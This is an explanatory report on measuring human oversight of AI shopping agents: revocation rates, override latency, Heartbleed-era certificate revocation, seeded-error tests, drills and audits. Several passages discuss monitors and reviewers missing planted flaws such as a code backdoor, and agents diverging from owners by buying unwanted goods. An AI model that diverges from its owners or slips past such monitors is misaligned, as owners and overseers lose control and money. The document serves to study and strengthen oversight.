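Providers would also have a reason to manipulate a published override rate if regulators or customers treated it as a target. If a low rate became a sign of quality, a provider could make the "cancel" button harder to find. If a high rate became proof of human control, a provider could add an obviously unwanted item to one order in 50 and let owners remove it. If owners caught every such item, the rate would be at least 2%, but they would have gained no control over anything they cared about.

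The simplest remedy is for providers to publish totals. Every three months, each provider could report how many mandates were active, how many payments its agents attempted, and how many stops came from owners, automatic limits, banks and shops. It could separate households from firms and leave out groups so small that a reader could identify someone in them. This would cost little and protect privacy fairly well, but readers would have to trust the provider's classifications and couldn't tell whether a shop had also counted the same cancellation.

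An auditor could check the totals by following a random sample of purchases through every company involved. This would expose far fewer people's records than a central database would. The auditor should draw some purchases from the provider's list and others from the shops' or networks' lists, because a provider could omit unfavorable cases from its own. Sampling works less well when overrides are rare. If owners stop one purchase in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain only one override on average, so the auditor would need either a much larger sample or extra cancelled orders, with the results adjusted to account for them.

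Outside researchers could also analyse the full records inside a company's systems and take away only the results. They could test whether the override rate changed after a software update or a redesigned cancellation screen, a change that might not show in quarterly totals. For the analysis to be independent, the company shouldn't be able to choose the researchers or veto what they publish. Even then, the researchers would need owners' permission to ask about purchases that went through unchallenged, and owners who agree may watch their agents more closely than those who refuse.

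## How should override frequency and latency be calculated, and tested against neglect?

Once a provider's records distinguish the owner's decisions from everyone else's, the revocation rate should be the number of revocations by the owner divided by the time that mandates were in force. Dividing by the number of mandates alone gives a misleading figure.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 household mandates (all figures for this provider are invented). The mandates were in force for an average of eight months each, or 80,000 mandate-months in total, which statisticians call the exposure. Owners revoked 640 of the mandates.

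revocation rate = 640 / 80,000 = 0.8% a month

If this rate stays constant and nothing else ends a mandate, the share that owners revoke within a year is

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹² ≈ 9.2%

Dividing 640 by 10,000 gives 6.4%, the share of mandates that owners have revoked so far. That share would be higher if the provider measured it a few months later. A new rival might also have 10,000 mandates and lose 0.8% of them a month, but if its average exposure were only two months, it would have 160 revocations and could advertise a rate of 1.6%.

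### Mandates that end in other ways

Owners didn't revoke the other 9,360 mandates. Of these, 2,400 expired, 960 ended because somebody closed the account, and 6,000 were still running when the records stopped.

Statisticians call the 6,000 mandates still running "censored" because the data end before showing whether their owners will revoke them. Each should add the months it has already run to the exposure. Leaving them out would give 640 revocations among 4,000 finished mandates, or 16%, which would make owners look much quicker to revoke than they are.

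Expiry and account closure are competing risks, events that remove the chance of a revocation. At this provider they end 3,360 mandates in 80,000 months, or 4.2% a month, so 5% of mandates end each month for one reason or another. The chance that an owner revokes a new mandate within a year is then

0.008 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹¹) ≈ 7.4%

The 7.4% is lower than the 9.2% because many mandates end before their owners would have revoked them. The provider can use the 7.4% to predict how many revocations it will see. The 9.2% is more useful for comparing owners whose mandates have different lengths, but it assumes that mandates that ended in other ways would have been as likely to be revoked as the rest if they had continued.

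That assumption can easily fail. An owner who dislikes his agent may let a mandate expire on Friday rather than bother to cancel it. Another may close her whole account because of what the agent bought. If all 960 closures happened for that reason, owners ended 1,600 mandates, and the rate is 2% a month. Unless the provider knows why people closed their accounts, it should publish both 0.8% and 2%.

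The rate may also change as a mandate ages. Suppose 400 of the 640 revocations came in a mandate's first month. The rate is then about 4% in that month and 0.34% in each later one, which gives 7.6% over a year instead of 9.2%. A provider's overall rate would rise if it suddenly attracted many new customers, even if mandates of any given age were no more likely to be revoked than before. Publishing separate rates for new and old mandates avoids this problem.

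### Per mandate, per payment or per dollar

An owner can override payments many times under one mandate, so there are several reasonable ways to count overrides. The next table shows invented data over two years for the same 1,000 owners, who could have stopped any payment.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Amount spent | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Overrides | 400 | 600 |
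| Value of the payments stopped | $16,000 | $60,000 |
| Overrides per mandate | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Share of payments stopped | 2% | 1% |
| Share of spending stopped | 2% | 5% |

In the second year the agents placed many more small orders. Owners mostly left those alone and stopped more of the expensive ones. A writer could cite the fall from 2% to 1% as evidence that owners were losing interest, or the rise from 2% to 5% as evidence of the opposite.

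The rate per mandate shows how often an owner has to step in. The rate per payment is the one to use with the catch rate, because each payment is a separate chance to miss something. The rate per dollar shows what share of the money people redirected, but a few large orders can dominate it. A provider should publish all three rates and the number of owners who intervened, since one owner could account for dozens of overrides.

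### Five parts of a delay

Override latency is easier to reduce if we know which part of the process is slow. Suppose a company's purchasing agent starts ordering the wrong air filters at 9:00.

| Part | When it ends | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An employee notices the wrong filters | 11:00 | 2 hours |
| Decision | A manager decides to revoke the mandate | 11:40 | 40 minutes |
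| Command | She finds the right screen and submits the revocation | 11:50 | 10 minutes |
| Propagation | The wallet and the shops receive it | 11:55 | 5 minutes |
| Effect | They stop the last order in progress | 12:00 | 5 minutes |

The latency is three hours from the first wrong order, or 20 minutes from the manager's decision. The money exposed in that time is

money exposed = spending rate × latency, up to what remains under the cap

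If the agent spends $300 an hour, the company has $900 exposed, or $500 if only that much remains under the cap. Without the cap, halving the detection time would reduce the exposure by $300, while halving the propagation time would reduce it by $12.50. A provider that advertises instant revocation may therefore have shortened the delay that adds least to the exposure.

The formula uses an average spending rate, but an agent could place a single $500 order at 9:01, so the cap is the only firm limit on what the company can lose before somebody reacts. A cap that resets is weaker, since the household agent's $60 weekly cap would let it spend up to $180 over three weeks. The final loss may be smaller than the exposure if the owner can return some of the goods.

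Pistillo and colleagues propose adding up three delays at AI companies that supervise their own agents: from an agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. They suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in the total as an alarm, since it may mean that reviewers have more flags than they can handle. They also want companies to report separately the flags that AI agents resolve without a person. Otherwise a company could automate its easy cases and report a falling average delay while its human reviewers got slower.

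An average also works badly when some errors never get a response. Suppose an audit finds 100 unwanted orders. Owners reversed 30 within an hour, 20 more within a day and another ten within a month, but never responded to the other 40. The median latency is one hour among the 60 reversed orders and one day among all 100. There is no 90th percentile, because only 60 orders got a response. It would be clearest to publish the cumulative shares (30% within an hour, 50% within a day and 60% within a month) and to state that 40% had no response by the end.

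### How researchers measured certificate revocation

Computer scientists have made similar measurements for web certificates, which, like spending mandates, stay valid unless somebody acts. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached, for example, a bank's real website by linking the site's name to a public key. The site proves its identity with the matching private key. Anyone who steals the private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or the site's administrator has it revoked.

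On April 7, 2014, the public learned about Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read private keys from a server's memory without leaving a trace. Administrators of affected sites should have replaced and revoked their certificates immediately. Researchers can usually find out when someone revoked a certificate, but it is difficult to tell who should have. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used Heartbleed as a natural experiment in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* because it gave them a list of certificates that should have been revoked and a date from which to measure the delay.

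The researchers examined certificates from the million most popular web domains and found 107,712 that existed before the announcement, hadn't expired by April 30 and had been used on at least one vulnerable server. Three weeks after the announcement, administrators had replaced about 27% of these and revoked fewer than 13%.

The number of revocations alone would have given a very different impression, because it rose almost fiftyfold, from an average of 29 a day to 1,414. Much of the increase came from one company, CloudFlare, which revoked 19,384 certificates at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how many domains revoked at least one certificate on a given day, and still found an increase of up to 40 times. So revocations can become far more frequent while most of the people who ought to revoke do nothing.

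They also had to separate responses to Heartbleed from routine replacements, since some sites replaced certificates often. Google replaced one of its certificates about every two weeks. They counted a replacement as a response only if it came after the announcement, the old certificate had more than 60 days left, and the site had replaced certificates for that name no more than twice in the previous five months or so. In 60% of the cases that passed this test, the administrator never revoked the old certificate. A household that switches to a new shopping agent but leaves the old agent's card token active makes much the same mistake.

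The share of vulnerable certificates that administrators had not revoked after *x* days closely followed the curve

0.830 + 0.179*e*^(−0.073*x*)

The first term is constant, while the second halves every nine and a half days. If the trend continued, about 83% of the certificates would stay valid until they expired. The median delay among administrators who did revoke would be roughly nine and a half days, but that figure excludes the 83%. The curve is based on only three weeks of data, so later revocations could have lowered the 83% share.

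Revocations dropped on each of the three weekends that Zhang and colleagues examined after the announcement, which suggests that people were causing the delays. Of the certificate authorities, the companies that issue and revoke certificates, 95% had issued a new revocation list within the previous 24 hours, so they weren't slow to publish. The researchers couldn't tell whether the delays came from the sites' administrators or from staff at the authorities, because they didn't have separate times for each request and its processing.

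Of seven administrators who answered an informal survey, several said they hadn't revoked their certificates because their servers held nothing sensitive or because they had fixed the software quickly. A quick fix offered less protection than they thought, since the flaw had existed for two years before it was announced. But they had considered the problem, so it would be wrong to treat every missing revocation as neglect. Recorded reasons were little help even for certificates that were revoked. Only 27% of the revocations that followed Heartbleed had any reason recorded, and about 1% had the obvious one, a compromised key.

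### Revocations that browsers ignored

A year later, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) tested whether revoking a certificate had any effect in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. They created their own certificates, revoked some of them and ran up to 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. None of the mobile browsers checked for revocation. Most desktop browsers accepted a site's certificate if they couldn't find out its status, so an attacker who blocked the status check could keep using a revoked certificate. Chrome also used a list of revocations selected by Google, which contained 0.35% of all revocations.

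An administrator could therefore act promptly and the authority could publish the revocation within hours, but a phone's browser would still accept the stolen key until the certificate expired. The first three parts of the latency would be short, yet the revocation would never take effect for that user. The same could happen under AP2, where shops don't have to check a mandate's optional status field.

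Liu and colleagues describe how administrators argued that they needn't revoke because browsers rarely checked, while browser makers argued that they needn't check because administrators rarely revoked. A low revocation rate for shopping agents could have a similar cause if owners have learned that the "cancel" button does little.

The revocation rate in the study also depends heavily on which certificates are counted. By March 2015, over 8% of unexpired certificates had been revoked, up from about 1% before Heartbleed. Among certificates that websites were still using, the figure was below 1%, because most sites stop using a certificate when they revoke it. The share of revoked mandates among those that agents still try to use would be low for the same reason.

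Some revocations had nothing to do with security. StartCom, which gave away free certificates, required customers to pay $24.90 to revoke an expiring one before they could get another for the same domain. Its revocation list had more than 290,000 entries. Some of those customers presumably wanted only to renew, so a revocation could mean that the customer was satisfied.

### Seeded errors

Heartbleed gave researchers a known set of certificates that needed attention. Researchers can deliberately create a known set of faults by seeding harmless errors among an agent's real proposals, then checking whether the reviewer stops them. Airport security in the United States does this by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

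Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to run two such tests on their own staff. One would plant flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, throughout the agents' work and measure the share that gets past the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. The other would give flawed proposals to the people who make decisions reserved for humans and measure how many they override. Outside testers have planted failures to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors miss, but no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

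A shopping agent's provider could do the same with its customers' prior consent. It might add a second ten-litre drum of detergent to an order notice, give the customer the usual time to cancel it, and remove it before the order reached the shop.

This would distinguish the two groups of owners who each stopped 0.95% of 10,000 orders. With 100 seeded errors in each group, the watchful owners should catch about 95 and the inattentive ones about five. Dividing the override rate by the catch rate then gives an estimate of how often the agent diverges:

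- watchful owners: 0.95% / 95% = 1%
- inattentive owners: 0.95% / 5% = 19%

The estimate works only if there are no mistaken overrides and the seeded errors are about as hard to notice as real ones. An oversized drum is easier to spot than a slightly worse brand of toilet paper, so using it would overstate how watchful owners are and how reliable the agent is. Some owners might also want the second drum, a problem the provider can reduce by seeding items the owner has explicitly told the agent never to buy.

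Sometimes nobody catches anything. That doesn't prove that the catch rate is zero, but it does limit how high it can be. If owners catch a share *p* of seeded errors, the chance that they miss all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*

If owners catch none of 60 seeded errors, their catch rate is probably no higher than 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 seeded errors with no catch. By the same rule, owners who catch all 60 could still be missing up to 5% of errors.

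The rule requires independent tests. Sixty seeded errors sent to one owner on holiday are little more than one test of whether he reads notices while away. If the provider sends five errors to each of 12 owners, and every owner either always looks or never does, there are effectively 12 tests and the bound is about 25%. It is better to send one error to each of many owners, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers.

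Testing also takes up owners' attention and can damage their trust. Owners might resent a provider that sends false orders, and some will cancel good orders because they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work, since reviewers behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Making the false orders rare helps, but then it takes longer to collect enough data.

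### Forced renewal and randomised notices

A provider can also test whether owners still want the mandate as a whole. It could choose 1,000 owners at random and end their mandates unless they renew, much as subscribers must update their payment details to keep a subscription when their card is replaced. The renewal screen should offer both "keep" and "end", so that the provider can distinguish owners who refuse from those who don't respond.

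Suppose 850 owners choose "keep", 60 choose "end" and 90 don't answer. At the usual rate, only about eight of the 1,000 would have revoked their mandates that month. So at least 52 more people ended their mandates when they had to decide, which suggests there was a backlog of unwanted mandates that the ordinary rate didn't reflect. If 50 of the 90 silent owners restart their agent within a month, they probably just missed the message. That leaves between 60 and 100 owners who no longer wanted the mandate.

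Satisfied owners have to renew or the agent stops buying their toilet paper, and some will press "keep" by reflex. Even a thoughtful renewal shows only that the owner approves of the arrangement as a whole. If asked in week seven, the household owner might have kept his agent because he liked it overall and hadn't yet noticed the air fresheners.

Randomising notices is a much less costly way to test whether owners pay attention to individual purchases. The provider could send a random half of its owners the usual message and the other half a prominent one with a photograph, the price and a "cancel" button. If the first group stops 1% of orders and the second 1.6%, the prominent notice caused the extra 0.6 percentage points, provided chance alone can't explain the difference. The comparison should include everyone in each group, whether or not they opened the message, because people who open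 notices are probably more watchful to begin with.

The extra overrides show that some owners weren't looking closely or found cancelling too much trouble. The orders they cancelled may not have been bad, so the provider should check whether owners soon bought the same items again. It could also vary the photograph and the button separately to see whether information or convenience led to the extra overrides.

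If the notice has no effect, the owners may be satisfied, or they may have ignored both versions. Research on website security suggests that the second explanation can be common. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, summarise earlier experiments in which researchers told operators about security flaws in their systems. The messages helped a significant fraction of operators, but the vast majority of systems remained unrepaired. Stock and colleagues then ran their own notification experiment on more than 24,000 domains to find out why the effects weren't larger. Few of the operators who did nothing can have wanted to leave their systems open to attack.

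### Revocation drills

A drill tests whether an owner could stop the agent if he wanted to. He revokes the mandate, and the agent (or a test program with its credentials) keeps attempting small payments until the wallet and every shop refuse them. This measures how long the command, propagation and effect take, and would reveal a revocation that never takes effect. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test by revoking their own certificates and checking which ones browsers still accepted. They also made the revocation lists unavailable, and a good drill would do the same with whatever service reports a mandate's status.

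A firm could extend the drill by having its staff do the agent's work for a day. If they couldn't manage it, the firm would have lost some of its ability to take the work back. Buying would be slower that day, and the firm might miss some discounts.

An announced drill can't measure detection or decision, since the owner already knows what to do. Staff may also look up the right screen the evening before. A firm could keep the date secret and combine the drill with a seeded error, which would measure all five parts at once, but it would need to make sure nobody cancelled real orders by mistake. As with a kill switch, a successful drill doesn't show that anyone would use the power.

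### Auditing purchases that nobody reviewed

The most direct way to find missed divergences is to ask owners later about purchases they let through. Suppose owners stopped 100 of 10,000 orders. An auditor draws a random sample of 500 from the other 9,900 and shows each owner what the agent bought, what it cost and what else was available. Owners say they would have rejected 40 of the 500, or 8%. That implies about 792 missed divergences among the 9,900, so

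catch rate = 100 / (100 + 792) ≈ 11%

Allowing for sampling error, the catch rate is probably between 9% and 15%. This assumes that all 100 overrides were justified, so the auditor should ask about a sample of those too. Each answer takes two minutes of an owner's time, worth 50 cents, so 500 answers cost about $250, plus the auditor's work. An annual audit is much cheaper than having owners check all 10,000 orders, which would cost $5,000.

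Owners' later answers are an imperfect standard. An owner may have grown to like an odd brand of detergent after using it for a month, or may say he would have rejected it because he has since found it cheaper elsewhere. He may also repeat the agent's argument for its choice, as many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. The auditor can limit this by showing owners the options available at the time without revealing which one the agent picked. In a firm, an experienced buyer who hasn't seen the agent's choice could decide afresh from the same options.

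The timing of the sample also matters. An audit that finds no divergence in 300 purchases puts the rate below about 1% by the 3/*n* rule, but only if the errors are independent. Yan and colleagues describe how a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and get a misleading result, which worsens its next diagnosis. A shopping agent that records the wrong size of bin bag could likewise make a series of bad orders. If all 300 purchases came from two quiet weeks, the auditor could miss the series. Spreading the sample over the year, and drawing extra purchases from the weeks after each software update, would make this less likely.

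Audits work best together with seeded errors, because audits measure what the agent has done and seeded errors measure what would happen if it got worse. Owners who miss most seeded errors but reject almost no purchases in an audit have a good agent but little protection against a bad update. If owners miss most seeded errors and reject many purchases in the audit, their low override rate comes from neglect or from obstacles to cancelling, and a drill can help show which.
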